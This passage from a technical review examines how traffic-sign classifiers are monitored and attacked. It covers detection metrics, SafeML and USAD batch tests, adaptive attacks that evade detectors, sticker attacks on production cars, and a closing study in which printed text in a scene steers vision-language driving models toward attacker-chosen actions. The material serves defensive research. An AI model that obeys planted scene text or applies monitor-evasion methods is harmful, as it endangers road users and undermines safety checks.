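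On CIFAR-10 with the network ResNet-110, the combined detector separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.999 for FGSM and above 0.999 for AutoAttack. For Square Attack, a black-box method based on random search, its AUROC was 0.960, compared with 0.975 for the logit test alone and 0.854 for the recovery test alone. The strongest competitor, a detector called BEYOND, had AUROCs of about 0.99 for all of these attacks, but it needs a large external network with almost 12 times as many parameters as the classifier. The additional networks of Yun and colleagues have about 1.5 times as many parameters as the classifier.

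Yun and colleagues, unlike Gasimov, also report how their threshold behaves on new images. They set it for a false alarm rate of 5% on 5,000 clean images, and the rate on another 5,000 was 5.58%. At that rate, a car that checks 200 signs a day would raise about eleven false alarms a day. When the clean images changed a lot for harmless reasons, the old threshold could flag too many of them. Setting a new threshold on clean images of the new kind brought the rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4% in five tests. This is a serious problem for a car, because the monitor could flag many clean images as attacks on a rainy night until someone collects clean images in those conditions.

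### Correct or flagged

Yun and colleagues summarise their results with a measure they call system robust accuracy. They take the images that the classifier read correctly before the attack and count those that it misreads afterwards without an alarm. Everything else is a success:

$$\mathrm{RA}=1-P(\text{misread and not flagged}).$$

One test used SimBA, a black-box attack, with up to 1,000 classifier queries per image and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The classifier alone read only 5.54% of the attacked images correctly. With the detector set for 5% false alarms, system robust accuracy was 97.62%, so 2.38% of the images were misread without an alarm. Since the classifier misread 94.46%, the detector missed about $2.38/94.46=2.5\%$ of the errors.

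The system robust accuracy of 97.62% is a good result for the classifier and detector combined. The classifier's true accuracy on these images was still 5.54%, and an accuracy estimate should be close to that number. System robust accuracy counts a flagged image as a success even though nobody has read the sign. A detector that flagged every image would score 100%, and false alarms on clean images don't lower the figure, so it means little without the false alarm rate.

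Nor can one calculate system robust accuracy from the classifier's accuracy and the detector's alarm rate alone. Suppose a classifier reads 60 of 100 attacked signs correctly and a detector flags 70 of the 100. If alarms and errors are independent, the detector misses 30% of the 40 misread signs, and the system robust accuracy is

$$1-0.4\times0.3=88\%.$$

But alarms and errors are seldom independent. If the detector flags all 40 misread signs and 30 of the 60 correctly read ones, no errors get through and the figure is 100%. If it flags all 60 correctly read signs and only 10 of the misread ones, 30 errors get through and the figure is 70%. If the measured figure is below the one for independence, the detector flags misread images less often than correctly read ones.

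The calculation also shows why the measure can't be used to estimate accuracy on the road. In the example, its value ranges from 70% to 100%, while true accuracy stays at 60%. Computing the measure also requires the correct labels, and anyone who has those can calculate true accuracy directly.

Flagging a sign may still be useful, because the car can then keep the previous speed limit or ask the driver. An unflagged error is therefore much worse than a flagged one. System robust accuracy is a reasonable measure of this kind of safety on attacked images, but it has to be weighed against the readings lost to false alarms on ordinary roads.

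### Attacks that take the monitor into account

Most of the detection results so far were measured against attacks that were not designed to evade the monitor. Tramèr's proof that detection is nearly as hard as robust classification is a reason to distrust these results. Gasimov acknowledges that the flow has not been tested against an adaptive attack. Kalita and Singh found that an adaptive attack could evade their consistency score, but when it did, it seldom changed the classifier's answer. They tried only one such attack and do not claim that their method is robust.

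Yun and colleagues found that adaptive attacks with a budget of 8/255 reduced system robust accuracy to between 21% and 34% at a false alarm rate of 5%. If every attack fooled the classifier, random alarms at the same rate would give a system robust accuracy of about 5%, so the detector helped, but most attacks still succeeded. With an adversarially trained classifier, system robust accuracy under an adaptive attack was about 93%. Some of that improvement may come from the classifier misreading fewer images rather than from the detector, but the combined figure does not show how much.

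These attacks are all meant to change the classifier's answer. Emde and colleagues studied attacks that change only its confidence, which could also make a confidence-based monitor flag correct readings as unreliable. Adversarial training reduces this problem but does not remove it.

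## Experiments with monitors that compare batches of images

Some monitors collect a batch of images and compare its statistics with those of clean images, because an attacker who can make one altered sign look normal may find it harder to make fifty look normal as a group. SafeML uses this comparison to estimate whether a classifier is still accurate, and researchers have tried SafeML on traffic signs several times. A separate group of methods, called statistical adversarial detection, tests whether a batch contains altered images.

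### How SafeML works

Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020), in *SafeML*, proposed a procedure that works with any classifier:

1. Before release, train the classifier on trusted data. For every class, store the distribution of each feature, such as the brightness of one pixel.
2. On the road, collect a buffer of unlabelled images and let the classifier label them.
3. For each class the classifier names, measure the distance between the distribution in the buffer and the stored one.
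4. Trust the classifier if the distance is small. If it is slightly too large, collect more images. If it is far too large, hand over to a person.

The distances compare empirical distribution functions. For a set of values, $F(x)$ is the share of them that are no larger than $x$. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between two such functions:

$$D=\max_x\,\lvert F_{\text{train}}(x)-F_{\text{batch}}(x)\rvert.$$

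Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in five training images, and 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in five new ones. At $x=0.3$, two of the five training values and none of the new ones are at or below $x$, so the two fractions differ by 0.4. No other $x$ gives a larger difference, so $D=0.4$.

The Wasserstein distance is the area between the two functions, which is 0.2 here because the whole set has moved by 0.2. The Kuiper distance adds the largest gaps in the two directions, which makes it more sensitive to a batch with the usual average but an unusual spread. The Cramér-von Mises distance adds up squared gaps, and the Anderson-Darling distance does the same but gives more weight to the two ends of the distribution. All five distances compare one feature at a time. Two pixels could always match in the training images and never match in the batch without changing either pixel's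 own distribution, and every distance would then be zero.

The argument for estimating accuracy from such distances is partly an analogy. If two classes overlap a lot, even the best classifier must often confuse them, and the Chernoff bound gives an upper limit on its error rate. SafeML substitutes the training data and the new data for the two classes, but the overlap between these datasets doesn't limit how often a particular classifier is wrong.

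*SafeML* reports results for an artificial dataset with two features and two classes that a straight line cannot separate. A linear classifier had an average accuracy of 59.1%, but the estimate was 77.2% using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance and 90.3% using the Anderson-Darling distance. For four better classifiers, with true accuracies of about 99%, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov estimate was about 93%. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov estimates therefore distinguished the weak classifier from the others, but they overstated its accuracy by 18 points, and overestimates are the dangerous kind of error for a safety monitor.

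### Signs already known to be misread

In *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software* (2021), Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues adapted the method to images and called the result SafeML II. Their convolutional network, trained on GTSRB, classified 97.97% of the test signs correctly. They split each 30 × 30 image into its red, green and blue channels and compared distributions pixel by pixel, with a buffer of 15 images.

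SafeML II also calculates a p-value for each distance by resampling the data 1,000 times. The p-value is roughly the share of resamples that give a distance at least as large as the observed one, and the method discards any distance with a p-value of 0.05 or more. This removed most of the background from maps of where misread signs differed from the training images. However, with 2,700 pixel values per image, about 135 distances would still pass the test by chance even if nothing had changed.

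The main example is the 60 km/h sign. The test set has 450 images of it, of which the network classified 435 correctly and 15 incorrectly. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022), whose authors include one of the designers of SafeML II, says that the sign experiment compared the misclassified images with randomly chosen training images. The buffer size fits this account, since it equals the number of misclassified 60 km/h images.

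A comparison like this can show that misread signs look different from typical training signs, for example because they are darker. It doesn't test the monitor, because choosing the misread signs requires the correct labels. On the road, a buffer holds whatever signs the car has passed. If 15 of every 450 signs are misread, about 60% of random buffers of 15 contain no misread signs, and most of the others contain one. The experiment doesn't show whether SafeML II can detect one misread sign among 14 correctly read ones, or how often it would raise an alarm over 15 correctly read ones.

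SafeML also puts misread signs in the wrong buffer, because it sorts new images by the class the classifier gives them. A 60 sign that the network reads as 80, for example, goes into the buffer for 80.

Aslansefat and colleagues compared estimated with true accuracy for five safety-critical classes. The Wasserstein distance gave the best estimate for three of them. One of the methods it was compared with was a Wilson bound, a lower limit on accuracy calculated from labelled data. For 435 right answers out of 450, the bound at their setting is 92.6%, about 4 points below the measured accuracy. The bound is designed to fall below the true accuracy, so having a smaller error than the bound is only weak evidence that an estimate is good.

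### How many images, and which threshold

SafeML users must choose the buffer size and the threshold themselves, so Farhad and colleagues developed a procedure for choosing both. They chose the buffer size with a power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to reliably detect a difference of a given size. For the starting threshold, they used the distance between the classifier's known errors and a sample of the training data. They then raised the threshold in small steps to reduce false alarms.

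Their first experiment used driving data from the CARLA simulator, not images. A classifier labelled a simulated car's driving style as safe, moderate or dangerous. The power analysis gave a minimum of 91 samples. They added a margin of about 30% and used 120, or four seconds of simulation. With the simplest classifier, the mean Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from the training data was 0.019 for correct answers and 0.083 for wrong ones.

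They then tested whether the threshold separated good batches, with 80% accuracy, from bad batches, with zero accuracy. It did so reasonably well for the moderate style and much worse for the dangerous one. Even a perfect result would not show whether the monitor can distinguish 80% from 60%, and a real decline in accuracy is likely to pass through that range.

The second experiment used GTSRB. The network classified 99.73% of the signs correctly, which left too few errors to study, so Farhad and colleagues removed one class of sign from the training data and kept it in the test data. Accuracy fell to 97.5%, and most of the errors were signs of the missing class. They measured distances on the network's last layer instead of on the pixels. With enough images, the distances completely separated wrong answers from right ones. This is good evidence that SafeML can recognise a group of unfamiliar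 signs. It is little evidence about familiar signs that the classifier misreads, because these made up a minority of the errors.

### From a distance to an expected error rate

A threshold only divides batches into acceptable and unacceptable ones. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023) converts the distance into an expected error rate, so it is the version of SafeML closest to an accuracy estimate.

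In one experiment, researchers built calibration batches with known accuracies spread evenly from 0% to 100%, measured each batch's distance from the training data, and fitted a curve to the results. On the road, the monitor would measure a batch's distance and use the curve to estimate its error rate. The researchers used batches of 50 signs and reduced the 100 features of the network's last layer to 11. Raw pixels separated high-accuracy batches from low-accuracy ones less clearly than these features did, which casts some doubt on the pixel comparisons in SafeML II.

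The errors came from artificial weather and blur, which lowered the network's accuracy from 99.6% on clean validation signs to about 64% on the damaged test set. Farhad and colleagues calibrated the curve on fog and frost, then rejected every batch with an expected error rate above 50%. For each distance, the table gives the number of batches rejected, how many of those were good, and how many bad batches were missed.

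| Rejected / wrongly rejected / missed | Frost and fog | Frost and snow | Motion and defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramér-von Mises | 9 / 3 / 2 | 12 / 6 / 2 | 15 / 7 / 0 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 11 / 0 / 1 | 14 / 7 / 3 | 13 / 5 / 0 |
| Wasserstein | 14 / 7 / 2 | 20 / 13 / 1 | 16 / 8 / 0 |

The curve missed few bad batches, even with types of damage that were absent from the calibration set, but a third to two-thirds of its rejections were mistaken in most cases. (The perfect-looking zero for Kolmogorov-Smirnov is doubtful. The number of bad batches should be the same for every distance, and most of the frost and fog results imply 8 or 9, but this one implies 12.)

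With a stricter limit, an expected error rate of 40%, there were far more bad batches and the curve did better. On frost and fog, the version using the Cramér-von Mises distance caught 109 of 132 bad batches and wrongly rejected 16 good ones. With the same distance, the older method, using the threshold from the 2022 study, caught none. With the Wasserstein distance, it caught all 132 but wrongly rejected 353 good batches. The old thresholds came from an experiment with a missing class, so they were poorly suited to fog. An attack could make the new curve wrong in the same way, because the curve is accurate only if a given distance always corresponds to the same error rate.

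### One image against a whole class

In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) applied SafeML to a platoon (a line of automated vehicles that closely follow a leader). A Bayesian network combines the sign reading and SafeML's output with speed, distance and sensor quality, and calculates the probability of each of six safety states.

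One study tested single images instead of batches. It compared each image's pixel values with those of training images from the class that the classifier had predicted, and flagged the image if the p-value for any colour was 0.01 or less. The study selected signs that the classifier had misread and gave detailed results for two of them, a 70 sign read as 60 and an 80 sign read as 120, with every p-value at 0.0000.

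Such extreme p-values are weaker evidence of an error than they seem. The pixels of one photograph share its lighting, so their brightness values nearly always cluster more tightly than those of a whole class photographed in all weathers. A test that treats hundreds of related pixels as independent evidence will probably also flag many correctly read images. The published scenarios are consistent with this, as SafeML flagged two of the four correct readings, but ten selected scenarios are too few to calculate a false alarm rate.

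SafeML still had a clear effect on the platoon. Without it, the network gave the fully safe state a probability of 42% as long as the car kept to the speed limit it had read, whether or not that reading was correct. When SafeML flagged a slow-moving car's sign reading, the most probable state was a critical failure of the classifier, at 54%. A flag can therefore override otherwise normal readings, even if it is a false alarm.

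### SafeML and attacked signs

None of these studies tested SafeML on adversarial images. Aslansefat and colleagues mention cyber-attacks as a reason for using the monitor, and Arshadizadeh and colleagues list adversarial input as a possible cause of the critical state, but the images their classifiers got wrong were all ordinary test signs. The attack data in *SafeML* are records of attacks on a computer network, not inputs altered to fool the classifier.

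A rough calculation suggests that the pixel version would miss a small attack. Suppose the brightness of a pixel follows a normal distribution across clean signs, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and an attack raises it by 8/255 in half the signs and lowers it by 8/255 in the rest. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the clean and attacked distributions is then about 0.003. If the attack raises the brightness in every sign, the distance is about 0.06. Both are smaller than the distances that arise by chance between clean signs and the training data, which average about 0.2 for a buffer of 15 signs and about 0.12 for a buffer of 50.

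An attack causes much larger changes in the last layer, so the later versions of SafeML have a better chance of detecting it. But they compare each image with the class that the classifier named. If a successful attack makes the deep features look natural for the wrong class, as Gasimov suspected, this comparison may show nothing unusual. A crude attack might instead push the features far beyond their normal range and be detected. No published SafeML experiment on signs shows which happens more often.

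### A statistical test for attacked batches

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, did test their method on adversarial images. It compares a batch with a reference set of clean images and doesn't sort the images by predicted class. The test has three steps:

1. Calculate a statistic that measures how much the two sets differ.
2. Mix the two sets together, divide the mixture at random into two new sets, and recalculate the statistic. Repeat this 100 times.
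3. Raise an alarm if the original statistic is larger than 95% of the recalculated ones.

If the batch is clean and comes from the same source as the reference set, random division changes nothing important, so the false alarm rate is at most 5%.

An earlier test, SAMMD, uses a statistic that essentially compares the average position of the two sets in the space of the classifier's features. Zhou and colleagues found that this misses much of what an attack does, and they replaced it with two others. Variance discrepancy compares how widely the features spread. If $V$ is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of images in a set, the statistic is

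$$(V_{\text{clean}}-V_{\text{batch}})^2.$$

If the average similarity is 0.6 in the clean set and 0.4 in the batch, the first statistic is $(0.4-0.6)^2=0.04$. The second statistic measures how each image's features vary when slight random noise is added to the pixels, and compares this variation between the clean set and the batch. The consistency checks on single images use the same idea. USAD combines the two statistics and accounts for the correlation between them.

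The table gives the detection rates for a ResNet-50 classifier of ImageNet photographs, with batches of 50 images, all adversarial. A test that raised alarms at random would have a detection rate of about 0.05.

| Attack and test | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, SAMMD | 0.107 | 0.310 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| AutoAttack, USAD | 0.748 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BIM, SAMMD | 0.102 | 0.158 | 0.467 | 0.970 |
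| BIM, USAD | 0.196 | 0.634 | 0.989 | 1.000 |

At the standard budget of 8/255, both tests detect nearly every batch. At 1/255, USAD is far better against AutoAttack, but it still misses four in five batches attacked with BIM. When the classifier is a vision transformer, a different type of network, USAD detects every batch from all five attacks even at 1/255.

An attacker on the road is unlikely to alter every sign. On CIFAR-10 photographs, Zhou and colleagues mixed clean images with images attacked by PGD at 4/255:

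| Altered images in a batch of 50 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 0.828 | 0.620 | 0.344 | 0.196 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.350 | 0.038 |
| Variance discrepancy alone | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.778 | 0.060 |

When 10 of the 50 images in a batch were altered, USAD raised an alarm only about a third of the time, and its simpler component did better alone. The combination is more useful against adaptive attacks. When PGD was also set to keep the statistic low, the detection rate of variance discrepancy for batches of 10 fell from 1.000 to 0.186, while that of USAD fell only to 0.818. With batches of 20, USAD's rate rose to 0.998. This supports the idea that a group of altered images is harder to disguise than a single one. But every image in those batches was adversarial, and the study's iterative attacks took only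 five steps, so an attack with more steps might evade detection more often.

Zhou and colleagues did not test traffic signs, which could trigger false alarms simply because the car has changed roads. The limit on false alarms holds only if clean batches resemble the reference set, and 50 signs from a motorway contain a different mix of classes from 50 signs in a town. The researchers acknowledge that harmless changes can trigger the test, although they report that their two statistics clearly distinguished one such change from an attack.

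### Why an alarm is not an accuracy estimate

A USAD alarm means that a batch probably differs from clean images, but it doesn't show what share of the batch the classifier has misread. Suppose a classifier reads 95% of clean images and 2% of altered ones correctly. In batches of 50, its accuracy is 39% when 30 images are altered, 21% when 40 are and 2% when all 50 are. USAD detected all three kinds of batch every time, so its alarm doesn't distinguish between these accuracies. Zhou and colleagues used only adversarial images that had fooled their classifier, so their detection rates don't cover attacks that leave its answers unchanged.

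How often alarms occur is more informative than a single alarm. Take a detector that checks images one at a time. Let $F$ be the share of clean images that it flags and $T$ the share of attacked images that it flags. If a share $q$ of all images are attacked, the overall alarm rate is

$$A=(1-q)F+qT,$$

and solving for $q$ gives

$$q=\frac{A-F}{T-F}.$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With accuracy $a_c$ on clean images and $a_a$ on attacked ones, the accuracy estimate is

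$$(1-q)\,a_c+q\,a_a.$$

Let $F$ be 5%, $T$ 90%, $a_c$ 95% and $a_a$ 2%, and suppose an attacker has altered 10% of the signs. The alarm rate is $0.9\times0.05+0.1\times0.9=13.5\%$. The formula gives $q=0.085/0.85=10\%$, and the accuracy estimate is $0.9\times0.95+0.1\times0.02=85.7\%$, which equals the true accuracy. Random variation is a minor problem, since the standard error of the estimate is about 1.2 percentage points with 1,000 signs.

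If the attacker switches to a new attack that the detector catches only 30% of the time, true accuracy is still 85.7%, but the alarm rate falls to 7.5%. The operator doesn't know that $T$ has changed and still divides by 0.85, which gives an attacked share of 2.9% and an accuracy estimate of 92.3%, so the fall in alarms looks like an improvement. A 30% detection rate is realistic, since adaptive attacks reduced the detector of Yun and colleagues to roughly that level.

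The other quantities in the formula can change as well:

| What happens on the road | Alarm rate | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% attacked, everything as calibrated | 13.5% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| 10% attacked, new attack caught 30% of the time | 7.5% | 92.3% | 85.7% |
| 10% attacked, new attack caught 5% of the time | 5.0% | 95.0% | 85.7% |
| 10% attacked, but the classifier still reads 70% of those signs | 13.5% | 85.7% | 92.5% |
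| No attack, but rain raises false alarms to 15% | 15.0% | 84.1% | 95.0% |

For a batch test such as USAD, the formula estimates the share of attacked batches, and $T$ depends on how many images in each batch the attacker has altered. If every batch of 50 contains 10 altered images, the CIFAR-10 results suggest that the test would raise an alarm for about 35% of batches. An operator who assumes that every image in an attacked batch is altered, and so sets $T$ to 100%, would conclude that 32% of batches are attacked. Using accuracies of 95% on unaltered images and 2% on altered ones, the operator would then estimate overall accuracy at 66%, when the same two accuracies give a true value of 76%.

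An operator who doesn't know $T$ can still calculate an upper limit on accuracy. If the detector caught every attack, an alarm rate of 7.5% would mean that $0.025/0.95=2.6\%$ of the signs were attacked. If it caught fewer, more signs must have been attacked, so accuracy is at most 92.6% if the other figures hold. There is no useful lower limit, because the same alarm rate would occur if the attacker had altered every sign and the detector caught 7.5% of them. Accuracy would then be 2%.

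## Tests on real roads and in production cars

To turn an alarm rate into an accuracy estimate, an operator needs to know how often the classifier reads attacked signs correctly. Laboratory studies measure this on image files, but an attack on a real sign must still work after printing, in changing light and through a moving camera. The car may also combine dozens of frames before it shows the driver anything. Researchers first tested altered signs on their own recognisers and later on the systems in production cars.

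### The first drive-by tests

Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *(Extended Abstract) Rogue Signs*, fixed a video camera behind a car's windscreen and drove towards printed posters at about 10 mph, starting some 80 feet away. They ran every fifth frame through their own recogniser, a detector for round shapes followed by a classifier trained on GTSRB. They had full access to it when they designed the posters. In the frames where the detector found the poster, the classifier gave the label the attacker wanted 95.74% of the time for altered traffic signs, 95.24% for signs with an invented design and 56.60% for altered logos, with two posters of each kind.

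These percentages measure how consistently each poster worked from frame to frame, excluding frames in which the detector missed the poster. Because there were only two posters of each kind, the percentages are weak evidence of how often a new poster would work.

The recogniser already had a simple monitor that discarded low-confidence readings. This worked on ordinary logos, such as one that the recogniser read as "bicycles crossing" with a confidence of 0.59. But the recogniser read an altered logo as a stop sign with a confidence of 1.0. In digital tests, the labels of ordinary logos also changed with the viewing angle, while those of altered logos mostly stayed the same. A monitor that checked for agreement between frames would therefore have rejected few altered logos.

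Sitawarin and colleagues designed their attack to withstand changes in angle, brightness and size. When they applied such changes to digital images, 3.6% of their adversarial signs stopped working, compared with 89.75% of those from a standard attack. Many attacks that succeed on image files may therefore fail on a printed sign.

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman International, a car electronics supplier, tested a production car whose recogniser they knew nothing about. They drove past altered speed-limit signs at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in the Negev desert and recorded the recogniser's output from the car's internal data network. About 40% of the signs fooled the car, and those signs fooled it on almost every lap.

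The 40% applies to signs that had passed a strict selection. Morgulis and colleagues started with about 1,500 designs, displayed them on a television screen, photographed them from many angles and tested the photographs on a second classifier. About 100 designs passed, and the researchers chose the final signs from these by hand. They do not state how many they printed. So 40% is a plausible success rate for a patient attacker but would be far too high for an arbitrary altered sign.

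Their scoring also differs from a measure of accuracy. They counted an attack as successful if the car showed the attacker's speed limit or if the recogniser froze, which it sometimes did for about a minute. They counted it as a failure if the car read the sign correctly or did not react. But failing to react to a valid speed limit is also an error, so the error rate on these signs was at least 40%. During a one-minute freeze, a correctness monitor would have no readings to check, and a car at 50 km/h would travel more than 800 metres.

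### Four production cars

Wang and colleagues presented a much larger test at a security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they call the cars C1 to C4 and say only that they are among five named models, from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both, which makes five functions to test.

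They used three published sticker attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, because other researchers had shown that each could hide a physical sign from networks it was not designed for. They designed each attack against two substitute networks and tested 30 combinations of attack, network and car function. They ran each combination three times on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph. A run counted as a successful attack if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

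All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked and two worked in all three runs, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The table compares this rate with those that the attacks' original papers reported for unfamiliar networks.

| Attack | Original paper | Production cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 10% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 10% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0% |
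| Average | 51.6% | 6.67% |

The attack with the best published results did not work on any of the cars, although its inventors had reported success against one unnamed commercial vehicle. The published results therefore did not predict which attack would work on a production car.

Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from C2, which still read every attacked speed-limit sign. The low average success rate therefore understates the risk to owners of C2, because an attacker with access to that model can try several stickers and keep the ones that work.

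Three runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a sticker had a 60% chance of working in each run, it would still fail three times in a row about 6% of the time. Wang and colleagues reply that each run gives the recogniser several chances to read the sign, so the result is more reliable than a single yes or no. But the low speed probably made the stickers less likely to work. A sticker must hide the sign throughout the car's approach, and the last 50 metres take about 22 seconds at 5 mph, compared with about three seconds at 35 mph.

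Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the traffic-sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands and none from the fifth.

New physical attacks continue to appear, such as the one in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025). It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the comparison on newer production cars.

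### Signs that a car remembers

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the published rates and their own to what they call spatial memorisation. Most commercial systems store a detected sign's type and position until the car has passed it.

To test whether cars retain a detection after a sign disappears, the researchers displayed a sign in front of a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 retained the detection in every trial, even after a minute, but C1 never did. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for three seconds at most.

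Such a memory makes hiding a sign difficult, because the attack fails if the car reads the sign correctly even once during the approach. Making the car detect a nonexistent sign becomes easier, because one false reading is enough.

But memory cannot fully explain the low success rate. None of the attacks fooled C1, which has no such memory, and the only car that missed stop signs was C2, which has it for those signs. Differences between the networks probably matter too, but outsiders cannot check this.

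### Errors per frame and errors per sign

Memory also means that accuracy on single frames can differ greatly from accuracy on the signs a car passes. Suppose a car passes ten signs and captures ten frames of each. Its classifier misreads 40 of the 100 frames, always giving the same wrong label for a given sign, so its accuracy per frame is 60%. The share of signs that the car displays wrongly, shown in the table, depends on which frames the classifier misreads and how the car combines the frames.

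| Rule for combining frames | First four frames of every sign misread | Last four frames of every sign misread | All frames of four signs misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first reading | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Keep the latest reading | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Take the majority | 0% | 0% | 40% |

Even a perfect estimate of per-frame accuracy might not narrow down the per-sign accuracy at all. To estimate per-sign accuracy, the operator needs to know which frames show the same sign, how the errors are spread among those frames and what rule the car uses to identify a sign from several frames.

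Wang and colleagues derive a similar result for attacks that hide or invent signs. They divide the approach into $m$ stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If an attack succeeds in stretch $j$ with probability $f_j$, and the stretches are independent, the probability that it hides a sign from the car is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j,$$

and the probability that it makes the car display a false sign is

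$$1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j).$$

With five stretches and a 50% chance of success in each, an attack that hides a sign succeeds 3.1% of the time and an attack that makes the system detect a nonexistent sign succeeds 96.9% of the time. Averaging over frames would give 50% for both.

They applied the first formula to printed stop signs filmed outdoors and tested published networks instead of cars. In the first three rows, the attacker had full access to the network. The last row is the average result of the three attacks on six networks they were not designed for.

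| Hiding attack | Success per frame | Calculated success per sign |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| Unfamiliar networks | 39.1% | 12.6% |

The RP2 attack shows why the two measures differ so much. It hid the sign in nearly every frame taken from more than 20 metres away, but in only 10% of frames taken from between 5 and 10 metres. A car that remembers the signs it has detected would almost certainly recognise the sign before reaching it.

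SIB also has a version that makes a stop sign appear. With full access to the network, its success rate per frame was only about a third of the hiding version's, but its calculated success rate per sign was 87.6%, almost twice the hiding version's. Comparing the two attacks by their success per frame would therefore misidentify the more dangerous one.

These per-sign figures are rough, because nobody outside the companies knows how quickly a car memorises a sign. The experiments show only that one second is enough. For an attack that hides a sign in 90% of frames over 30 metres, with the car travelling at 25 mph, the formula gives a success rate of 75% if memorising takes a second and 0.3% if it takes a twentieth of a second. Wang and colleagues averaged over this range. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a sticker that fools the network in one stretch will often fool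 it in the next, which would make the true success rate of hiding attacks higher than the formula gives.

They did not test attacks that make a car mistake one sign for another, which are the attacks most relevant to a correctness monitor. Such an attack on a speed-limit sign has to work at close range if the car replaces earlier readings with later ones. Otherwise, it has to work when the car first recognises the sign.

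### A detector that votes over a video

Several frames of the same sign can also help a monitor detect attacks. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) combines an adversarial detector's outputs on successive frames by majority vote.

Their single-frame detector, VisionGuard, brightens the image and runs the classifier again. If $g$ is the softmax output before brightening and $g'$ is the output afterwards, it calculates

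$$D(g,g')=\sum_c g_c\log\frac{g_c}{g'_c}$$

in both directions and flags the image if the smaller of the two values exceeds a threshold. One of their classifiers had a threshold of 0.43. With two classes, a change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5 gives a score of 0.37, which passes. A change to 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.79, which triggers an alarm. The method resembles the consistency score of Kalita and Singh, but it uses the whole softmax output.

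Taking a majority vote across frames improves a detector only if its verdict on each frame is right more than half the time. If the verdicts are independent and each is right 90% of the time, the majority of three is right 97.2% of the time. If each is right only 34% of the time, the majority is right 26.8% of the time, and adding more frames lowers that figure further.

Kaur and colleagues tested this with phone videos of stop, yield and 35 mph signs, some with RP2 stickers. The videos averaged about 12 seconds and started about 15 metres from the sign. On clean 35 mph signs, voting over all earlier frames raised VisionGuard's accuracy from 85.4% to 98.6%. On attacked 35 mph signs, voting lowered the accuracy of a rival detector designed for digital noise from 34% on single frames to 11.2%.

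Successive frames of a video look much alike, so a detector's verdicts on them are not independent. If the detector is wrong on most frames of a video, a long vote makes it wrong on nearly all of them. This may be why voting did not always help VisionGuard. On attacked yield signs, its accuracy rose from 86.3% on single frames to 90.2% with a window of 30 frames, but fell to 83.3% when the vote included all earlier frames.

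Kaur and colleagues did not try to estimate the classifier's accuracy, but their results allow a rough check. The table compares the share of frames VisionGuard left unflagged, after voting over all earlier frames, with the share the classifier read correctly.

| Signs in the video | Frames not flagged | Frames read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Clean stop | 93.0% | 93.8% |
| Clean 35 mph | 98.6% | 93.8% |
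| Clean yield | 100% | 99.2% |
| Attacked stop | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Attacked 35 mph | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Attacked yield | 16.7% | 22.3% |

The two shares differ by at most 6 points, so counting unflagged frames would have given a useful accuracy estimate in all six cases. This is the most encouraging result from physical signs, but the conditions were favourable. The stickers almost always fooled the classifier, and it seldom misread a clean sign, so the signs with stickers were almost exactly the ones it misread. Kaur and colleagues had also chosen the threshold using signs attacked in the same way, and the stickers targeted only the classifier. An attack designed with the detector in mind could make the two shares diverge, and a vote over many frames would then make the wrong verdict look more certain.

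### Printed text and vision-language models

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Such a model can read any words in the scene, including those an attacker has put there. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested whether printed instructions could change a model's driving decisions.

The researchers used two models, GPT-4o from OpenAI and the smaller, openly available InternVL2.5. Newer models have since overtaken both. One test used DriveLM, a research system that asks the model a series of questions about a road scene and then chooses an action. Another used a small robotic car with a second robot blocking its path, so the right decision was to stop. The table shows how often the model chose the action the attacker wanted. The DriveLM figures come from images the researchers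 had not used to design the attack.

| Test | No attack | With printed text |
|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| DriveLM, InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, GPT-4o, text on the robot ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% |
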